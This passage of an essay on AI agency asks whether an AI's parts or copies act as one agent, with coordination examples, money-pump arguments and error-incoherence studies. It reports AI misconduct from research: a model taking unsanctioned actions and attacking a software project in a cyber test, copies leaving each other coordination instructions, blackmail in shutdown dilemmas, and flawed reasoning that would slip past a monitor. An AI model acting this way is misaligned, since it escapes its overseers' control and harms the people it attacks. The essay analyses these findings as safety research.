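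The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish their tasks. Anthropic had already found a small example in 2025. When given a hint about the answer to a hard maths problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the suggested answer to find steps that would lead to it. If a model's reasoning had no link to its current goal, we would expect some of its mistakes to help the goal and others to hinder it. Mistakes that consistently help the goal suggest that it was influencing the reasoning, and so that the two were too closely connected rather than too loosely.

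All this makes the finding look more like one system responding differently to two situations than like two systems with their own aims. A better test would be to find the neurons that matter when the model judges an attack harmful, then check whether they are active while it attacks and whether strengthening them makes it stop. The evidence also comes from simulations, and some models suspected they were in one, although the researchers think this suspicion had little effect on their main results for Mythos 5.

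The closest human failure is condemning lying and then lying. A person who does this can remember condemning it and may feel some pressure to be consistent. In the experiment, however, the run that answered the question and the run that continued the attack started from the same summary but never exchanged anything, so the answer could not influence the attack.

### How far alignment training carries over

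Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of carry-over in older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas such as one in which an AI facing shutdown could blackmail an engineer. Nearly all the safety training of the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations without tools, and it did not reliably prevent misconduct when the models could take actions.

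The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in the dilemmas:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
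| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on examples close to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits. Training on the advice did better in those audits, even though the advice came from ordinary conversations in which the AI had nothing to decide. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped when combined with stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, the combination cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

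Training the model to advise people had a large effect on its actions, so the two abilities must have a good deal in common. If separate parts with separate goals handled advice and action, the training should have had little effect. The weaker effect of training on similar dilemmas suggests that a model can learn a habit tied to particular situations without learning the principle behind it. Likewise, a child may learn not to take biscuits from the tin but still take them from a plate.

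Other results fit the idea of parts better, if a part can be a role that the whole network plays. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was then moving away from the character shaped by its safety training and towards the science-fiction AIs in its training data. They also found that, after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. If goals belong to a role rather than to a group of neurons, an AI's conduct could still change with the role it plays.

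Better training does not always carry over, however. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a model documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through its training. The effects of the bad documents tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. The kind of document made little difference on realistic tests of conversation and action. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Uneven training of a single network would explain both sets of results, so neither requires separate parts.

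It may also be possible to close the gap between answers and actions. In the 100 scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack in 60 percent of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent. But Anthropic's later models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would remain in situations they took to be real.

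### Incompatible plans at the same time

Weak common control can cause trouble even among parts with the same goals. Suppose a company has £100,000 in an account and two copies of its AI each try to buy a machine for £60,000. Both check the balance at the same moment, find enough money and place an order. Both checks were correct, but the company has spent £20,000 more than it had. Programmers prevent this by making each purchase reserve the money before any other can go ahead. This gives the copies common control of the account, though nothing else may coordinate them.

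Without such controls, an AI might promise the same delivery slot to two customers, or hire staff for a project that it is closing elsewhere. An observer could mistake this for dishonesty or a change of mind. People also make incompatible plans, but having one body usually forces them to choose when they act. Someone who accepts two dinner invitations for the same evening will miss one. An AI could attend both dinners and make opposite promises at each, and nothing in its situation would reveal the conflict.

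Writing one word at a time constrains a single language model much as a body would, because its internal processes must settle on the next word. Anthropic found such competing processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, one process leads the model to respond that it doesn't have enough information. When a name is familiar, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, another process suppresses that default and lets the model answer.

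The model declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not know. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it replied quite consistently that Batkin played chess. The same thing can happen without intervention if the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Separate processes explain this well, because changing one of them changed the outcome as predicted. But they are small processes inside one network, and their conflict ended in a single answer, even if it was wrong.

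Separate runs of the same model can behave differently. In the Institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 percent. If each of ten copies working on such a task independently had that chance of taking an unsanctioned action, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − (34/43)¹⁰, or about 90 percent. The system would therefore usually break a rule that each copy usually keeps, unless something could stop the copy that was about to break it.

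This difference between runs is not evidence that the model contains parts with different goals, because chance affects which words a model produces, and a small early difference can lead to very different situations later. Identical copies may therefore need common control as much as specialised parts do.

### Updating one part at a time

When parts have no shared fate, developers can replace, copy or update one of them without changing the rest. This can go wrong even if the new part is better than the old one. Suppose a hospital uses 800, 1,000 or 1,200 doses of a drug each week, each equally often. A forecasting part of its AI predicts the coming week's use, an ordering part brings the stock up to the forecast, and a reporting part answers the pharmacists' questions.

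The old forecasting part took the average of 1,000 doses, added a 20 percent reserve and passed on the figure 1,200. This was enough for the busiest weeks. Then the developers update it:

1. The new forecasting part passes on the average, 1,000, and puts the likely range in a separate field. Its predictions are now closer to what the hospital actually uses.
2. The ordering part has not changed. It ignores the new field and brings the stock up to 1,000. One week in three, the hospital is 200 doses short.
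3. The reporting part still assumes that the forecast includes a 20 percent reserve. It tells a pharmacist that the hospital expects to use 833 doses and has 167 in reserve, when there is no reserve at all.
4. The forecasting part learns from the number of doses that the hospital gives out, and the hospital can't give out doses it doesn't have. Busy weeks now go into the records as 1,000 doses, so the average falls to (800 + 1,000 + 1,000) / 3 ≈ 933. With only 933 doses in stock, the hospital runs short two weeks in three, and the next average is about 889. The forecast keeps falling towards 800.
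5. The shortages eventually set off two responses. The ordering part places a large emergency order, while the reporting part advises the wards to switch to another drug. The delivery arrives just after the wards have stopped using it.

None of the three parts has broken down, and all of them aim to keep patients supplied. Steps 2 to 4 come from missing information, and step 5 comes from missing control. Conflicting goals would make the problem harder to notice. For example, if the ordering part's training had rewarded low spending, the falling forecasts would have looked like success.

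*Modularity* points out that self-contained parts are easier to inspect and debug, but inspecting the new forecasting part on its own would only have confirmed that it was more accurate. The developers would have had to test all three parts together, preferably with a few busy weeks in a row. They could then have sent the reserve as a separate figure that every part used, and recorded requests that the hospital could not fill.

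A pharmacist doing all three jobs would probably not make this mistake. After changing how she forecasts, she would usually remember when ordering that the figure no longer included a reserve. People do sometimes change a belief without changing the habits that go with it. A British visitor to France may know that cars drive on the right and still look the wrong way before crossing. But the visitor is directly exposed to the traffic, and one near miss will probably correct the habit. The forecasting part is not directly exposed to a shortage, and it receives no information about one unless somebody sends it.

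It also helps that each part can be replaced separately. The hospital could restore the old forecasting part the same afternoon, whereas a person can't undo a bad habit that quickly.

The Claude 4 models had a milder version of this problem inside a single network. They had become much better at using tools, but their safety training still consisted mostly of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues later added tool descriptions to some of those conversations and made the instructions more varied. The models then improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks. Uneven training explains this well without separate parts, since the same weights produced both the new abilities and the old restraint. With separate parts, the mismatch could be greater, because improving one part would not change the others.

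Giving every part the same new training may not realign them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could adopt different values from identical alignment training if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how a model should behave. Developers who gave the hospital's three parts the same training on patient safety would therefore have to check what each part had learned.

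### Better coordination than people have

The parts of an AI could also be much better coordinated than those of a human mind. The forecasting part could attach its whole calculation to every figure, and the reporting part could read out the real reason for an order instead of reconstructing one. Developers could switch every part to a new version at the same moment, or switch none if one new version failed its tests. A brain has no such mechanism, and its two hemispheres may need years to adapt to each other after surgery.

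An AI's goals might also be more consistent than a person's. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura argues that people don't really have strong, stable final goals and spend much of their time trying not to notice that their goals conflict. Kaura expects a designed system to do better. That may be true, but current developers do not write goals directly into a model. They train it and then find out what it learned, and the uneven results of alignment training suggest that consistent goals are hard to produce this way.

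Copies of one model seem the easiest parts to coordinate, because they start with the same knowledge and tendencies. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one copy of the model left written instructions for how other copies taking the same test should coordinate. These copies were clearly separate parts, and they needed only a place to leave messages, not a purpose-built link. We can't tell from one attempt how well copies would cooperate in general.

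Copies can still end up with different goals if their instructions differ. Suppose a hospital instructs two copies to each keep a different ward supplied, and there are ten doses left. The copies will compete for them even though their weights are identical. If the hospital instead instructed both to do what was best for all its patients, they would have no such reason to compete, and with the same records they would probably agree on where the doses should go.

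Close coordination also spreads mistakes. Suppose a hospital has two independent checks on its orders, and each misses a dangerous error 5 percent of the time. Both will miss the same error only 0.25 percent of the time. If the second check is a copy of the first and works from the same records, it may miss nearly every error the first one misses, so the rate at which both fail could stay close to 5 percent.

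Sharing reasons can weaken a check in the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues describe another incident in which Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. The same reasoning might have misled a person. Designers may therefore want to keep some parts of an AI less well informed about each other. In the hospital, a part that counted the doses on the shelves for itself would be a more useful check than one that relied on the ordering part's records.

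## Whether the parts would come to act as one agent

A check that keeps its own records may be worth having, but most loose coordination is wasteful. For example, two copies of an AI might overspend their company's account, or a hospital might receive a drug just after its wards have stopped using it. An AI far more capable than people would presumably notice such losses and could try to prevent them, so poor coordination between its parts might disappear as it improved. Several writers on AI safety have argued for something like this, starting from a puzzle about trading pizza.

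### Paying to go in circles

In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a slice of mushroom for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, which leaves them with the slice they started with and one penny less. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) tells a similar story about a job candidate who keeps paying a dean to exchange one contract for another and ends up with the first contract again, having lost $60. Both people followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some respect they cared about and worse in none.

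A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose three parts of an AI choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | A | B | C |
| Part 2 | B | C | A |
| Part 3 | C | A | B |

Parts 1 and 3 prefer A to B, parts 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and parts 2 and 3 prefer C to A. If the majority decides, the AI will pay a small fee to move from C to B, another to move from B to A, and a third to move from A back to C. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem with voting in the eighteenth century.

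Parts that share a goal can also waste resources. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives the budget saves. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one patient, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. Suppose one part of an AI pays for transplants and another pays for dialysis, each from its own budget. If the dialysis budget runs out while the other part is still paying for transplants, moving $1 million from transplants to dialysis would save 30 people instead of one, provided the hospital had enough patients for ten more machines. Apart from complications with very large purchases, the two parts can avoid all such waste only by spending as if a life had the same price in both budgets.

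More generally, Yudkowsky claims that an agent that avoids all such waste will behave as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

This is a claim about behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the parts would merge. The transplant and dialysis parts could stay separate, with different skills and software, and use the same price. Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect consistency takes too much computation in complicated problems. But a much more capable mind could still look consistent to us, because we might be unable to spot its remaining lapses.

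A system can have a reason to be consistent as a whole without any part of it acting on that reason. If training rewarded the transplant part only for transplants, the 29 extra lives are no loss by its standards, and perhaps no part has information about both budgets. Pressure to be consistent might have to come from outside the system. Developers could retrain a system that wastes money, and customers could switch to a rival that doesn't, but both can respond only to losses they notice.

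### A committee whose members have vetoes

Even a system under strong pressure to avoid losses may not need a single utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) revisits an argument from Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* about a committee of subagents in which any member can veto a change. If one member prefers anchovy pizza and another prefers mushroom, the committee keeps whichever it already has. It accepts a swap only if at least one member gains and none loses, so the members' total utility rises with every swap, and no series of swaps can bring the committee back to where it started.

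Yet no utility function describes the committee's choices. In Wentworth and Lorell's version, both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David ranks anchovy above both and John ranks it below both. The committee will not swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. If we treated each refusal as a tie, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then be equal, although both members prefer pepperoni.

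Such preferences are incomplete, and an undivided mind can have them as well. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them, even if the egg came with an extra dollar. A person who valued the two equally would choose the egg with the dollar. So when an AI refuses to trade in either direction, it may contain two subagents with vetoes, or it may have no way of comparing the options.

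Thornley's main point is that the theorems don't show what people cite them to show. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. One of these is completeness, which rules out gaps like the one between the egg and the album. The theorem does not show that an agent with such gaps must lose anything.

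An agent with gaps in its preferences can lose if it is careless. Someone who has the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar short. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, someone who had given up the egg and the dollar would refuse to take the egg alone. He shows that if an agent's preferences aren't circular, and it can foresee the trades and reason ahead, it can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences.

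The rule requires the system to remember which options it has turned down. If one part of an AI makes the first swap and another part makes the second without any record of the first, the system loses the dollar even though each part chose sensibly. Incomplete preferences are therefore safer when a system's parts share information.

### What an agreement would change

Vetoes can also stop a committee from getting things that all its members want. Suppose two subagents receive two proposals, one after the other:

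| | Effect on subagent 1 | Effect on subagent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the first | −1 | +10 |
| Accept only the second | +10 | −1 |
| Accept both | +9 | +9 |
| Accept neither | 0 | 0 |

Subagent 1 vetoes the first proposal and subagent 2 vetoes the second, so each finishes with 0. If they could bind themselves in advance to accept both proposals, each would get 9.

Wentworth and Lorell now think that subagents would have an incentive to keep making agreements like this until the group behaved like one agent with one utility function. In this example, the subagents could agree to accept any proposal that raises the total of their two utilities. Each of the two proposals raises the total by 9, so they would accept both. They would refuse a proposal that lowered subagent 1's utility by 1 and raised subagent 2's by 0.5, because the total would fall. Under this agreement, the pair always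 chooses the option with the highest total, as a single agent would if it cared equally about both subagents' aims.

Adding the utilities together won't always suit both sides. If proposals of the first kind arrive 20 times for each one of the second kind, accepting every proposal gives subagent 1 a result of 10 − 20 = −10, which is worse than having no agreement. Wentworth and Lorell suggest holding a lottery before any proposals arrive. Suppose subagent 2 gives up its veto for certain, while subagent 1 has a one in four chance of losing its own. Subagent 1 can then expect 10 − 20/4 = 5, and subagent 2 can expect 200/4 − 1 = 49. After the draw, the pair again acts like a single maximiser, but if subagent 1 keeps its veto, that maximiser gives far more weight to subagent 1's aims.

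The agreement has to be binding because the proposals arrive one at a time. Once subagent 1 accepts the first, it has lost one unit and subagent 2 has gained ten. Subagent 2 would lose one by accepting the second, so it does better by breaking its promise. If subagent 1 can predict this, it will veto the first proposal and both will finish with 0. The subagents also need to communicate, since otherwise subagent 1 may never learn how much subagent 2 stands to gain. Loosely coordinated parts may have no way to communicate or enforce agreements, so the argument works best for parts that are already fairly well coordinated.

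Repeated dealings could take the place of enforcement. Suppose that after each pair of proposals there is a chance q of another pair, and that subagent 1 never cooperates again after a broken promise. Breaking the promise saves subagent 2 one unit, but it forfeits 9 units from every later pair, and the expected number of later pairs is q/(1 − q). Keeping the promise is therefore better when

9q/(1 − q) > 1

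which means whenever q is above 10 percent. Parts that will work together for years easily meet this condition. A temporary copy that will disappear after its current job doesn't, and neither does a component that developers are about to replace. A shared fate makes agreements easier to keep, just as it gave evolution a reason to connect the parts of an animal.

The two subagents could also gain their 9 units each without becoming a single maximiser in general. If they know that both proposals are coming, they can vote on a plan to accept both. Each prefers this plan to doing nothing, so they don't have to agree on how to weigh one's loss against the other's gain. Subagent 1 could still veto a proposal of the first kind that arrived alone and unexpectedly.

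If the subagents make their plans earlier, they have fewer opportunities to veto. Suppose two subagents expect a single proposal, which is equally likely to give either one 10 units and take 1 unit from the other. Before it arrives, a promise to accept it is worth (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 units on average to each of them, even though one will regret it. More capable parts can foresee more of the situations they might face and agree in advance on how to handle them. This seems to me the best reason to think that greater capability would make the parts choose more like one agent.

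Wentworth and Lorell offer their argument as an informal sketch and list several ways it could fail. For example, bargaining might break down, or the subagents might expect different proposals and find no terms that suit them both. Bets or insurance might help in that case.

Financial markets suggest how serious these obstacles can be. Traders are intelligent, can talk to each other and can go to court over a broken contract. Yet Wentworth and Lorell point out that most economists deny that most real markets behave like a single agent with one utility function. If the economists are right, someone could profit by arranging the missing contracts, but nobody has yet arranged them all. The cost of finding, writing and enforcing contracts may be enough to keep even capable parties far from acting as one agent. An AI's parts might coordinate much more easily, especially if developers could install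 the same rules in all of them at once.

Developers won't always want the parts to reach such agreements. Thornley has proposed giving an AI deliberately incomplete preferences so that it doesn't resist shutdown, and the proposal led Wentworth and Lorell to return to the subject. If subagents can remove the gaps in a system's preferences by bargaining, they might remove this protection too.

### Parts that pursue their own targets

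Greater capability can also help a part evade the rest of the system. In *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that tries to form accurate beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to measure its own success. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the believing part, it may find it easier to fool the believing part than to succeed. Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating the two parts as separate agents is not very realistic, but they argue that a design shouldn't depend on its parts being about equally capable. A superintelligence whose parts improved at different rates could therefore become less coordinated as it became more capable.

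An ordinary division of labour can create such conflicts. An AI that builds houses might assign one part to build stairs. If that part's only goal is to build stairs, it may use timber that the roof needs. If its goal is to build a good house, it faces the same problem as the whole AI, so dividing the work has not made the problem any smaller. The part needs a narrower goal that still takes the rest of the house into account. The AI also has to check the part's work, and a part that learns to pass the check may get better at looking successful instead of at building stairs.

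In reply, Rohin Shah pointed out that the argument seems to assume parts with long-term goals. A part could pursue its goal for a limited time or with a restricted set of actions. For example, a stair-builder that runs for an hour and has no control over the timber can do little harm to the roof. This is a good answer for parts that engineers design deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant also think such parts might not be very hard to keep aligned with the whole system.

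They are more worried about parts that nobody designed. Training searches a huge range of possible networks for one that performs well, and that network may contain a process with its own goal, as long as pursuing that goal gave good results during training. Their example is evolution, which selected animals for reproducing and produced, among others, people, who want many other things. Such a part would have no time limit or list of permitted actions, because the developers may not know it exists.

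Past good behaviour is also weak evidence about such a part. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that should only ever print 1 and whose code nobody can understand. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Among programs of a given length, the longest wait before a 0 grows with length faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no practical amount of testing can rule out a late failure in every case. Subagent 1 would have the same difficulty if its only evidence about subagent 2 were a record of kept promises. Unlike people, software parts could inspect each other's code before making an agreement, but a trained network's weights are still very hard to interpret.

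### Whether smarter systems are less coherent

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggests that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People are apparently the smartest animals, yet they constantly change their goals and undermine their own plans. Acting only to pursue one well-defined goal is a severe constraint, and he expects it to be harder for more complex systems to satisfy.

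To test this idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five raters then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without being told the hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

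The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question covered several things, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A woman who runs a business, raises children and plays the violin is hard to describe with one simple goal, but her activities may not undermine one another. A sea anemone does so little that it has few opportunities to undermine itself. Sohl-Dickstein allows that crows may seem less coherent than sea anemones only because we understand fewer of their actions.

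The choice of institutions could also have produced part of the result. A firm that is both unintelligent and incoherent usually fails before anyone would list it. The surviving firms usually have at least one of the two strengths, so the less intelligent ones will tend to be more coherent, even if intelligence and coherence are unrelated in firms generally.

A less coherent agent may still be more effective if it is more capable. Sohl-Dickstein suggests multiplying an agent's capability by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. By this rule, a system with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 50, while a system with a capability of 1,000 that applies only a fifth coherently has 200. He accepts that the trend towards incoherence might reverse if a sufficiently intelligent system examined its own behaviour and made itself more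 coherent.

### Measuring the consistency of errors

Sohl-Dickstein later worked on a study that replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally ran each model at least 30 times on every question and divided its errors into two components:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its answers vary but their average is nearly right.

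A single software test shows what the measure does. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose the model's code passes in a share p of the runs. Then

- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

and variance divided by error is exactly p. So a test that the model passes half the time has an error-incoherence of 50 percent, while a test that it never passes has an error-incoherence of 0.

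The study tested models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the measure that compares probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

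Across these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder problems take longer, the researchers controlled for difficulty by splitting the runs on each problem at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

Failures can become more common on harder problems without becoming more incoherent, though critics call the link between difficulty and incoherence obvious because anyone makes more random mistakes on harder problems. Suppose a model always passes 90 of 100 easy software tests and always fails the other ten. Its score is 90 percent and its error-incoherence is 0. On 100 harder tests it passes each one half the time, so its score drops to 50 percent and its error-incoherence rises to 50 percent. If every test within a group had the same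 pass rate, the harder group would have the lower error-incoherence. The study's result therefore means that a larger share of the failures on long problems come from things the model sometimes gets right.

The results for model size were less clear. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were also less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions their errors were more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. In their summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

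They also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers, as theory predicts. For example, if bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.009 and the error-incoherence from 90 to about 47 percent. This is a simple form of common control, since the system acts on the average rather than on each run's own answer. Averaging works less well for an AI that acts in the world, because actions such as sending emails can't be averaged after they are taken.

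### A nearly perfect system can look incoherent

The critics' main objection is that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how much error there is. If a model passes a software test in 999 of 1,000 runs, its error is 0.001, of which 0.000001 is bias² and 0.000999 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 99.9 percent. A broken model that fails every time scores 0 and so counts as perfectly coherent. A superintelligence could therefore do almost everything right and still score very high. Hägele and colleagues say they are studying what errors look like, not how often they happen, so the objection limits what we can conclude from the measure but doesn't show a mistake in the calculation.

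They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power station gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. But the measure compares results across runs and does not test whether the steps within one run serve a single purpose. If we count the nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's test as failures, and the other 34 as successes, the error-incoherence is 34/43, or about 79 percent. Yet in one of the nine, the model attacked a software project, which takes a series of steps towards one end.

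Inconsistency between runs would still make some dangers less likely. If ten copies each had an independent 9 in 43 chance of taking unsanctioned actions, a plan that needed all ten to do so would start only about once in six million attempts. But if the copies could leave each other instructions, as one copy of Mythos 5 tried to do, their actions would no longer be independent, and they could coordinate unsanctioned actions.

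### What variation between runs reveals about parts

A language model's runs can differ because its words are chosen partly by chance, even if it has no separate parts. Programmers can remove this variation without changing the network by always taking the most probable word. Variation can even be a sign of skill, since a good rock-paper-scissors player has to be unpredictable.

Parts can also disagree without causing any variation between runs. The three parts that vote on plans A, B and C will make the same circular choices in every run, because their rankings and the voting rule don't change. Their variance would be 0, although they disagree about every pair of plans.

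In the experiment with small networks, Hägele and colleagues always took the most probable next symbol, so a network would follow the same path every time it started from the same point. The variance there came from differences between 4,096 starting points. "Variance" therefore covers random choices in one experiment and sensitivity to the starting point in another, and neither requires subagents.

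Correlations between choices within a run would be better evidence. Suppose a company's AI makes two decisions about each supplier, one on price and one on delivery dates, and each decision is harsh in half the runs. If the decisions are independent, both will be harsh in a quarter of the runs. If each run is controlled by one of two parts with different goals, one harsh and one lenient, both decisions will be harsh in half the runs. Scoring each decision separately would give the same error-incoherence in both cases.

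Even the second pattern would not prove that the AI had two such parts, because a single network that has written a harsh message about price may continue in the same tone about delivery. To test for separate parts, researchers would have to find the neurons or components that matter most in the harsh runs and disable them. If a separate part is responsible, the harsh decisions should largely disappear while the generous runs stay much the same.
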